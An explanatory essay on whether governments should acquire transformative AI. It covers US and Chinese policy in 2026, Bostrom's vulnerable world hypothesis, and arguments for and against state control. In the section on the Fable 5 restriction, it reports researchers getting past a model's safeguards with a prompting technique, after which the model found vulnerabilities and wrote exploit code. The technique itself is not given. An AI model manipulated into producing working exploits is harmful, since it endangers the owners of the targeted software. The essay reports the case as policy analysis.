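# Should Governments Be Allowed to Acquire Transformative AI?

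## What it means for a government to acquire transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two related terms are defined by ability rather than effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. A system that only sped up scientific research might be transformative without being either, but most people who argue about governments and AI have AGI or superintelligence in mind.

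People disagree about who should hold transformative AI. Some would give the state a monopoly, roughly as states have with nuclear weapons. Others would keep governments from acquiring it, leave development to private companies under public rules, or give it to a project shared by several governments. Still others would ban everyone, including governments, from building it.

The argument is so heated because of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term along these lines in 2002. Under the second half of the definition, a regime that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe even if it left billions of people alive, because they and everyone after them would have lost the chance of anything better. A tyranny that lasts fifty years and then falls does not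 count, however terrible it is. So a person who fears that a state with transformative AI would become a permanent tyranny is worried about an existential risk in the standard sense, as is a person who fears extinction.

AI could cause a catastrophe of this size mainly through loss of control or misuse. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, in ways people can no longer correct. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A government that used perfectly obedient AI to make itself impossible to remove from power would be misusing it without losing control of it.

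### Who could allow or forbid it

The word "allowed" is awkward when applied to a state, because no one has authority over a state the way a regulator has authority over a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor. The only parties that could refuse a government transformative AI are its own legislature, courts and voters, other states, and the companies that hold the models.

A legislature can refuse to fund a programme or forbid it by statute, and courts can enforce the statute or make the government pay for what it takes. American presidents have so far relied largely on powers they already had. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review.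 Congress has at least considered going further, since a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The essay treats this as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right because a draft bill is not binding.

Voters are a slower check. They can vote a government out after it has acquired transformative AI, but only if they know what it has acquired and the election is still real. Much of what US officials do with AI models is secret, so voters already have trouble knowing what their government has.

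Other states can restrain a government from acquiring transformative AI by agreeing a treaty with it or, if it won't sign and they have enough military or economic leverage, by threatening it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested an international body that could include China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The Cairo Review expected less from the talks that Washington and Beijing were then preparing. It thought they would produce, at best, narrow understandings about catastrophic risks and a way for the two governments to contact each other in a crisis.

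Frontier companies, which build the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples), can refuse to sell to a government because they control the technology it wants. They can also sell on conditions, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic also limited who could use Mythos, a model it introduced that year. Anthropic said Mythos did better than humans on some hacking tasks and could be dangerous if misused. It therefore kept the model from the general public and, as The Cairo Review recounts, gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. It also offered to help the US government defend against the risks of such models.

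Signals intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, look for ways into foreign networks. In this case, though, a private company built a tool that was clearly valuable to any state and decided who would get it. The NSA may have secret tools of its own, but the public evidence indicates that officials who wanted to use this one needed the company's cooperation.

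### The degrees of acquisition

A government can come by transformative AI a little at a time, and people who say they favour or oppose "government AI" often have different amounts in mind. In rough order, from least to most:

1. Buying access. An agency pays to use a model on the terms of a contract. The company normally keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies the weights has the model.
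2. Seeing models before release. Officials test or use a model before other customers get it. They learn what is coming but have no power to stop it.
3. Power to block. Officials can forbid a release or limit who may use a model. Further upstream, they can forbid the training run that would produce it.
4. Part ownership. The state holds shares in the company, with or without votes.
5. Nationalization. The state owns the company outright, including the weights and the computers.
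6. A single project. One centralized, state-led effort replaces the competing companies within a country or alliance.
7. A state monopoly. Only a government may build or hold the most powerful AI, and the law forbids everyone else to try.

The order is rough because it mixes ownership with authority, and a government can have one without the other. A government with a few percent of a company's shares and no veto over releases has less say over AI than a government with a veto and no shares. In 2008 US regulators took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives while private investors still held stock in both. Writers on AI call it "soft" nationalization when the state gains control without taking ownership. But Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),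 uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals and "hard" for government ownership. By his definitions, a 5% shareholding is soft nationalization, while a veto over releases is perhaps just regulation.

If the worry is what a government might do with the technology, authority and physical possession probably matter most. A minority shareholder cannot run the model, but an agency with the weights on its own computers can run it without asking the company's permission each time.

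### Where the United States stood in December 2026

Governments routinely buy access to AI models. Anthropic had put its Claude models into government and classified systems before its quarrel with the Pentagon. According to The Cairo Review, there were reports in early June that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model ordinary customers could not buy, to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

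Access before release has a more formal basis in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Trump gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the NSA would decide which models score high enough on the benchmark to be "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developers and the government would choose together.

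The 30 days come before the model is released to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who are supposed to get it early. Commentators tend to shorten this to a 30-day review before release. The benchmark also covers only hacking ability, so a model with dangerous biology skills but ordinary hacking skills would fall outside the scheme.

An official told reporters that the White House had finished its voluntary AI testing framework by the deadline and that talks on next steps had begun, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework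 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping a hacking benchmark secret avoids telling attackers what to look for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the test well. Mingyan Liu discusses this problem in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and outsiders lack the access to catch a mistake. Nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, either. Liu would keep the final decision with cleared federal agencies and add independent assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from the developers. This modest change would leave the arrangement voluntary.

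How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. On June 24, Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. AI executives reportedly came to believe that officials expected early access and regular consultation around big launches, whatever the order required. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that six companies also signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. In December 2026, the government's early access to new models still formally depended on companies' consent, though they were under considerable pressure to give it.

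#### The Fable 5 restriction

In the June order, Trump specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance for new AI models. But ten days later, his administration took a new model off the market.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of why it suspended two of its models. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report and on June 12 applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic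 to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic plays down the danger. Its staff found that several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities and that every model they tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier now stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned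 to users worldwide the next day.

The size of the risk is hard to judge from outside, because Anthropic has an interest in making the bypass look trivial and the government published no evidence. The legal point is clearer. Trump's promise not to create a licensing requirement applied to only one section of one order, and the same order preserved every authority that agencies already had by law, including export control. Formally the government restricted foreigners' access, but in practice it stopped a release for nearly three weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

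By the summer of 2026 the US government had shown that it could block a release, though it had no settled procedure for it. The Cairo Review, in an article written while the restriction was still in force, describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision. The episode began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the companies that build frontier models. The company that owns the computers may be more useful to a state that wants to block a model than the company that trained it.

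The restriction on Fable 5 ended long before December. The precedent outlasted it, as did Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its own research. Anthropic also asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. The restriction did not go as far as blocking a training run, since the model already existed.

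#### Shares in the companies

By early June, senior officials had held preliminary discussions with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to press reports that Thierer cites. Trump told reporters that the aim was to "create almost a partnership with the American public" and planned to meet the heads of the main companies. In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its last funding round. Mike Masnick collects these reports in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) and interprets the offer as a payment to keep the president from attacking the company. The reporting partly supports this reading, since it describes OpenAI as trying to defuse political pressure.

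Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, far more than the 5 percent in OpenAI's offer. A 5 percent stake would bring in money and, if the shares carry votes, a minor voice at shareholder meetings. With half of the votes, the government could block any resolution that needs a majority, although it would need at least one more vote to pass one. Neither proposal would by itself put model weights on a government computer. Both are mainly about who gets rich from AI, so someone worried about extinction or tyranny could fairly consider them irrelevant, unless owning shares turns out to be a first step toward control.

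The government has taken stakes in private firms, such as the chipmaker Intel. But the reported terms for OpenAI date from early July and describe an offer, and Sanders's plan is a proposal by one senator. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that either has been carried out.

#### Nationalization and beyond

Nothing the United States did in 2026 amounts to nationalization, a single project or a state monopoly, and the Cairo Review gives practical reasons to expect this to remain true for a while. The leading companies' cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products would complicate a takeover, which would also raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that courts could not settle quickly. The Cairo Review predicts an arrangement closer to the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting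 and government priority in a crisis.

Four developments could change this, in the same analysis:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning
- a large training run or jump in capability that officials find out about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

These are one analyst's guesses, and no government has adopted them as policy. But the analyst sees an early version of the first in Mythos. The government responded with a voluntary early-access scheme and a restriction on Fable 5 that it lifted within three weeks, and it did not seize anything.

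### Steering without seizure in China

China is the other country whose choices matter most, and the scale fits it less well. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that a state has little to gain from owning a company it can already direct, so it calls foreign observers' common assumption that Beijing could nationalize its AI companies overnight partly true but mostly misleading. The essay calls China's existing form of control state steering. Developers have to file and register their models. Officials can open a cybersecurity review, tighten the rules on data, allocate or withhold computing power, place orders through state-owned enterprises, or convey their wishes through Communist Party channels. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises has pushed them to build more computing capacity and support shared AI projects, which draws private firms into national plans while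 leaving them formally independent.

A takeover would also carry risks for Beijing. China's best AI companies depend on young engineers who could leave, on open research, on commercial customers, and on competition with each other. Official documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms, which suggests that planners know this. A nationalized company that lost its best researchers might fall behind even with priority access to state computers.

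Tougher measures would become more likely if one company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a major safety or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. They could also follow if an American lead frightened the Chinese leadership or if Chinese companies moved their computing offshore. Even then, according to the essay, tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions would probably come before any change of owner. This is an outside reading of policy documents, which reveal more about what the leadership wants than about how companies respond to officials. But it suggests that the power to block a release is a normal part of Chinese administration, whereas American officials had to rely on export law for it. On military use, however, the essay reports no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in their country's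 military industry, while American agencies use American models for intelligence work.

Each government's actions affect what the other, and everyone else, can acquire. When the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5, it gave governments and businesses abroad a reason to prefer Chinese models with openly published weights, which no American official can switch off. Those models are some months behind the best American ones. A government that settles for one can download the weights without having to sign a contract with a developer, take shares in it or seize it.

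## The case for a state monopoly

People who want only the government to hold the most powerful AI tend to give three reasons together: the technology is too dangerous to leave in many hands, the country has to get it before its rivals do, and nobody elected the people who are building it. These reasons support different policies. Someone who wants to contain AI should welcome a slowdown in every country, while someone who wants to beat China should want only China to slow down. Someone who objects that nobody elected Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might accept a law that gives Congress a veto and lets the companies keep their models.

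### Containing a dangerous technology

The best-known argument for containment is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general and gives AI only a few lines. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

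In Bostrom's terms, nuclear weapons were a gray ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Even if a government had closed the physics departments and confiscated the glass, the secret would still have got out, and a few hundred people among millions would have used it.

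The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
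- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold below existential catastrophe because even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept a lot more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. Governments that act on this threshold might therefore risk a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe, to prevent a disaster that might not be one.

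Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- "Easy nukes" (Type-1). Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring it about. How easy it has to be depends on the damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, civilization would probably survive. If the same five could make a germ that kills billions, it probably wouldn't.
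- "Safe first strike" (Type-2a). A few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. The Cold War might have gone this way if each side had been able to find and sink the other's missile submarines.
- "Worse global warming" (Type-2b). A great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0). The technology carries a hidden risk, so that responsible and well-coordinated people go ahead with it and cause a disaster by bad luck. The name comes from the remote possibility that a physics experiment could convert the planet into strange matter.

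Bostrom then considers the possible responses. Stopping all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would delay the danger, but would give no lasting protection where destruction stays easier than defense. Changing people's motives does surprisingly little against easy nukes. Bostrom guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause the disaster.

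That leaves preventive policing, to stop individuals, and global governance, to stop states. To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the feeds, and officers review whatever it flags. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. The system would have to be in place before it was needed, because there might be only hours or days of warning. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, global governance could be a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else. This is probably the closest he comes to endorsing anything like a state monopoly.

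### Extending the argument to AI

The argument about AI builds on the easy-nukes case. A model that can design pathogens or break into critical systems on request would give many more people the means of mass destruction. Only a few companies can afford to train such a model at first, but better algorithms keep lowering the cost, so small groups would eventually be able to train one too. If the resulting weapons are much harder to defend against than to use, governments should act early, while there are few developers and their data centers are too big to hide. Later enforcement would have to be more intrusive and would work less well.

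On this view, a government, or perhaps the American and Chinese governments together, should build transformative AI first and use the head start to keep everyone else from building it. The public could still use AI that officials had approved. A hospital, for example, could have a superhuman medical researcher as long as the model refused to work on bioweapons.

The argument depends heavily on whether attack is easier than defense. Supporters of the extension argue that this needs to be true of only one cheap weapon, because an attacker can pick the weapon that defenders have neglected, or release two germs at once. That seems plausible for biology, but it is very speculative for technologies that nobody has invented yet, and so a weak basis for a permanent monopoly.

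AI also resembles the safe-first-strike case. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a race to superintelligence in which the leader must choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. A national monopoly doesn't remove that choice if another country has its own project. It might even make matters worse, because Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could well increase the danger of conflict abroad. He points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Containment is therefore a decent argument for a worldwide monopoly, or for an agreement among the few states able to build the technology, but a much weaker one for giving one state a monopoly inside its own borders.

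### The arithmetic of many developers

Containment has a simple mathematical core. Bostrom notes that if many actors each have some independent chance of doing a thing, the chance that at least one of them does it approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose there are n developers and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. Each avoids one with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

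1 − (1 − p)^n

With five developers at 2% each, this comes to 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. With ten developers it is about 18%, and with 35 it is just over 50%. The 2% is an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure.

If a single government project also ran a 2% risk, replacing the five companies with it would remove almost four fifths of the danger. The project could be much more careless than any one company and still be safer than all five together, but if its risk were above 9.6%, the public would be safer with the companies. These figures have to cover all catastrophes, so the government's risk includes any chance that officials would use the AI to make themselves impossible to remove, and a company's 2% includes the chance of terrorism with its model.

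The formula holds only if the developers' failures are independent, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

Developers copy each other's methods, so they may share the same mistake. If they all fail together or not at all, five developers are no more dangerous than one, and the total risk stays at 2%. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that would make every developer fail, and the rest of each developer's 2% risk is independent. The total risk is then about 5.9%, so a government project must have a risk below 5.9%, rather than 9.6%, to be safer.

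But if rivals cut safety work to keep up with one another, as race models predict, then p rises with n and the total is higher than the formula gives. Developers can also protect each other, for instance when the others learn from one company's near miss or when one company's models help detect another's attack, which would make five developers safer than the formula suggests.

Foreign developers also complicate the comparison. If four of the five developers are American and the fifth is Chinese, an American monopoly would reduce the number of developers to two. If the Chinese developer's risk stays at 2%, the American project must keep its own risk below about 7.8% for the merger to be worthwhile.

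### Objections to the vulnerable world hypothesis

Critics who favor political liberty and fast, open research answer that new technologies can also protect against dangerous ones. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus without surveillance. If every dangerous technology has a countermeasure, developing many technologies at once improves the odds that the countermeasure arrives in time. But this argument ignores the difference between discovering a technology and deploying it. A terrorist has to release a virus only once, whereas the defenders have to make and administer billions of vaccine doses.

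Critics have a stronger objection to the remedy, a world police force. A state that polices everyone has to stay in power to do its job, which gives it a reason to crush dissent and to suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, starting with nuclear weapons and AI. And a state with the power to prevent a catastrophe may still use that power badly. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, but most governments still pay them because the recipients are well organized. Critics see no reason why a world police force would be less open to capture by interest groups.

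The astronomer Milan Ćirković raises a different problem in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size, and that totalitarianism enlarges it. The effect is named after a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance radicalizes more people, which makes the world more vulnerable, which seems to justify more surveillance. He would map possible technologies in advance, to find the black balls and leave them in the urn, and put serious effort into deradicalization.

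A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, although oppression plausibly produces some people who want revenge on everybody. If Bostrom's guess about motives is right, and halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, then doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly modest amount. In that case, neither deradicalization nor the vicious circle would change the risk very much.

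Bostrom's defenders reply that he never recommended a world police state. He calls his conclusion a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, one that counts in their favor but could be outweighed, and he expressly declines to say whether they would be desirable all things considered. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also lists many of the dangers his critics raise, including a captured world government that never lets anyone try an alternative. Ćirković also defends him on this point, because the measures Bostrom discusses become more drastic only as the threat becomes more severe.

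This reply seems right as a reading of Bostrom, but supporters of a monopoly still can't cite him as having settled the matter. It also doesn't address the claim that a state with such powers would raise existential risk overall, which would count against a monopoly even for someone who cares only about existential risk. Bostrom tentatively answers that a surveillance system that well-meaning people build in calm times might prevent a worse one that others would build in a panic, and that the designers could require several independent parties to consent before it operates. He leaves open how likely anyone is to manage this in practice.

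### Winning a contest with rival states

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the contest argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He was mainly forecasting that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but he also thinks the project is necessary.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will determine the military balance, so a lead of a few months could decide a war. He thinks startups cannot protect such a lead. If Chinese intelligence makes stealing the model weights its first priority, a private company will probably fail to stop it, and the company's safety precautions will then stop mattering because the thief will apply its own. Adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed facilities and physical protection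 for the data centers. Aschenbrenner thinks this need for security is almost enough by itself to justify a government project. The government would then use its lead to protect infrastructure and enforce a nonproliferation regime. Allies would be part of the project, and countries that agreed to stay out of the race would receive a share of the peaceful benefits.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also makes the espionage argument, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company. That is hard to check from outside. The report draws on a year of work on how to set up and secure a national project, and it concedes that this wouldn't be easy. If the claim is true, the companies need help from the intelligence services, but they could get it without giving up the models. A merged project might also be a better target, since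 one successful spy could take everything.

Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with AI companies to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he doesn't insist on outright nationalization. The companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, and private firms would develop civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed. He points out that this leaves far more in private hands than the rules for nuclear weapons, which let companies build components of a bomb but never possess a finished one. He envisions a single project with military uses reserved for the government, which falls somewhat short of a full state monopoly.

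A few months later, in November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, took up the idea. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most people call superintelligence.

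The concrete steps the Commission listed were more modest than the name. Congress would give the executive branch the money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which marks them as a top national priority. Companies would still do the building, and the recommendation doesn't forbid anyone else from trying. Both steps concern pace and scale rather than safety. A year later the Commission's first recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

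The contest argument can favor speed at the expense of caution. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose the Manhattan Project's physicists had calculated a 1% chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and had needed ten more years to be sure either way. Humanity as a whole would have wanted them to wait. But the project's leaders would have feared that Germany would not wait, and might well have gone ahead.

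Aschenbrenner imagines officials in much the same position. Their measurements of whether the AI is under control look ambiguous, and they are considering a three-month delay when they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He hopes that a national project would have a large enough lead to use part of it for safety, which rival companies would find hard to agree to do. That could work if the lead is real and the officials in charge are willing to give some of it up, but they may not be if their mandate from Congress is to race. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, only that leaving the job to startups is worse. A project in a hurry could easily exceed the 9.6% from the earlier arithmetic.

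### Democratic authority

The third argument would apply even if AI were safe and there were no foreign rivals. A handful of executives are making decisions that will affect everyone, and it is fair to ask who authorized them to do so. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) studies the power exercised through search engines, social networks and AI systems over how people deal with one another. He argues that such power can be legitimate if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people who have the authority to use it.

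A frontier company might do well on the first two of these conditions by having admirable aims and publishing careful rules for pursuing them. It would still lack authority, because neither its customers nor its shareholders chose it to govern. But Lazar's conditions apply to states as well. An elected government that ran its AI project in secret would have authority but lack a legitimate procedure, and one that used the AI against its opponents would fail the condition on ends.

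During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Altman wrote that it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute quotes the remark in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* and notes that cynics will discount it, since OpenAI had just signed its own defense contract. Altman concluded only that governments and companies may need closer partnerships.

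Wroe explains more fully than Altman why a company shouldn't hold so much power. AI that is good at programming may help build its successor, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up, and even a few dominant companies would be an unacceptable concentration of power. Companies exist to sell things and make a return, whereas a state exists to serve all its people and, if it is a democracy, answers to them. Because this argument depends on democratic accountability, it doesn't support a monopoly held by the Chinese government. It only partly supports an American one, since American voters are about 4% of humanity at most and nobody else would have a vote on what the project did.

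By the second half of 2026, writers on the American left were calling for nationalization, though for different reasons. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the companies may fail because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. They want the government to take over the companies if investors give up on them. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centers would run like local water or power utilities. Executives would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would be paid like civil servants.

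The plan aims for public AI that is merely useful, not transformative. Schneier and Sanders call AGI a fanciful and antisocial goal. They also assume that other private labs might survive and keep paying more. The plan therefore gives little support to the argument that the state should have a monopoly because AI is too powerful for companies. Its condition had also not been met by December 2026, when both companies were still in business.

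In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, argues that the government should seize AI companies without compensation and without waiting for a crash. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, sees this as a struggle over sovereignty that the people must win, and would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. To show the danger, he cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. That estimate strongly supports the authority argument, because if the people building a technology think it might kill everyone, then everyone has a claim to a say in whether they continue.

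Confiscation is a strange way to honor that claim, though. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so the courts would probably object. Ackerman also complains that AI is becoming embedded in the national security state, which is where the models would most likely end up after a seizure.

Taken strictly, the authority argument calls for public control over the important decisions, and possessing the technology is only one way to get it. Aschenbrenner argues for possession by comparing AI to the armed forces. Democracies, he says, keep nuclear weapons in check through a single chain of command, laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, rather than by letting private companies have their own arsenals. He argues that these safeguards have held for a very long time, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed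 when first tested.

He also warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup. He adds in a note that the executive wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president with the same technology might likewise not need the cooperation of the generals.

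## The case against letting governments hold it

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that a government would probably handle transformative AI less carefully than a company would, the opposite of what supporters of a state monopoly mostly take for granted. He wrote that governments have bad incentives on existential risk, so involving them would raise it.

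### What governments gain from

Tabarrok describes a government as thousands of officials who each pursue their own interests under fairly loose constraints. They succeed by focusing on the next election, outdoing rival governments, and giving benefits to small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense. Nearly all the harm of an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders or after the current politicians had left office. Tabarrok therefore expects officials to neglect that harm, much as they have run up public debt and subsidized fossil fuels.

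He thinks the most likely problem is military competition. Rules for private companies would not stop governments from racing to put AI into their armed forces, or from wanting it for propaganda and predictive policing. Government control would probably slow AI down overall, but it would slow civilian uses much more than weapons. People who want AI to slow down should therefore not assume that state control would bring the slowdown they want.

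Tabarrok also doubts that politicians would understand the problem. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been referring to jobs. Even a successful campaign can turn out badly. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act in 1970, which strictly limited what the federal government could do. Tabarrok complains that its procedures now delay solar farms and high-speed rail, while oil, gas and highways have exemptions.

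The point about borders is weaker than it seems. Suppose an American project carried a 1% risk of killing everyone. Even for a government that cared only about Americans now alive, the expected loss would be 3.4 million lives, more than twice as many as the country has lost in all its wars. That ought to make even a selfish government cautious, though not as cautious as the rest of the world would like. By the same reasoning, we should expect a company to be even less careful, because its owners and staff are a far smaller group. The military point is stronger, because governments, unlike companies, sometimes compete by killing people.

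Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied under the post that people who favor regulation know how often it goes wrong. They think a world without it is in even more danger, and he compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die otherwise. The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that the case for regulation depends on how likely doom is. He thinks regulation strict enough to satisfy someone who puts the chance of doom above 80% has a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at making AI do what people intend. For someone who puts the chance of doom at 10%, that risk may not be worth taking.

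Another commenter asked how leaving companies unregulated would keep governments from working on AI. It wouldn't, because keeping governments out takes a law that binds them, and Tabarrok's own account of incentives suggests they would be reluctant to pass one.

### Innovation and speech

Adam Thierer's objections, in his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, would apply even to well-meaning officials. Thierer describes markets as a way of discovering which technical approaches and business models work. Nobody knows beforehand, so companies try many and the unsuccessful ones fail. If the government owned AI companies, or large parts of them, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which approaches to develop, and Thierer expects this would lead to stagnation. Small stakes would create some of the same problems, because a government that owns 5% of OpenAI makes money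 when OpenAI beats its competitors.

The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government stakes in technology companies have a consistently bad record. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The government has no business in AI* says that a future administration might, for example, require a public data center to employ only union workers or use only American equipment, which would make the center cost more and take longer to build.

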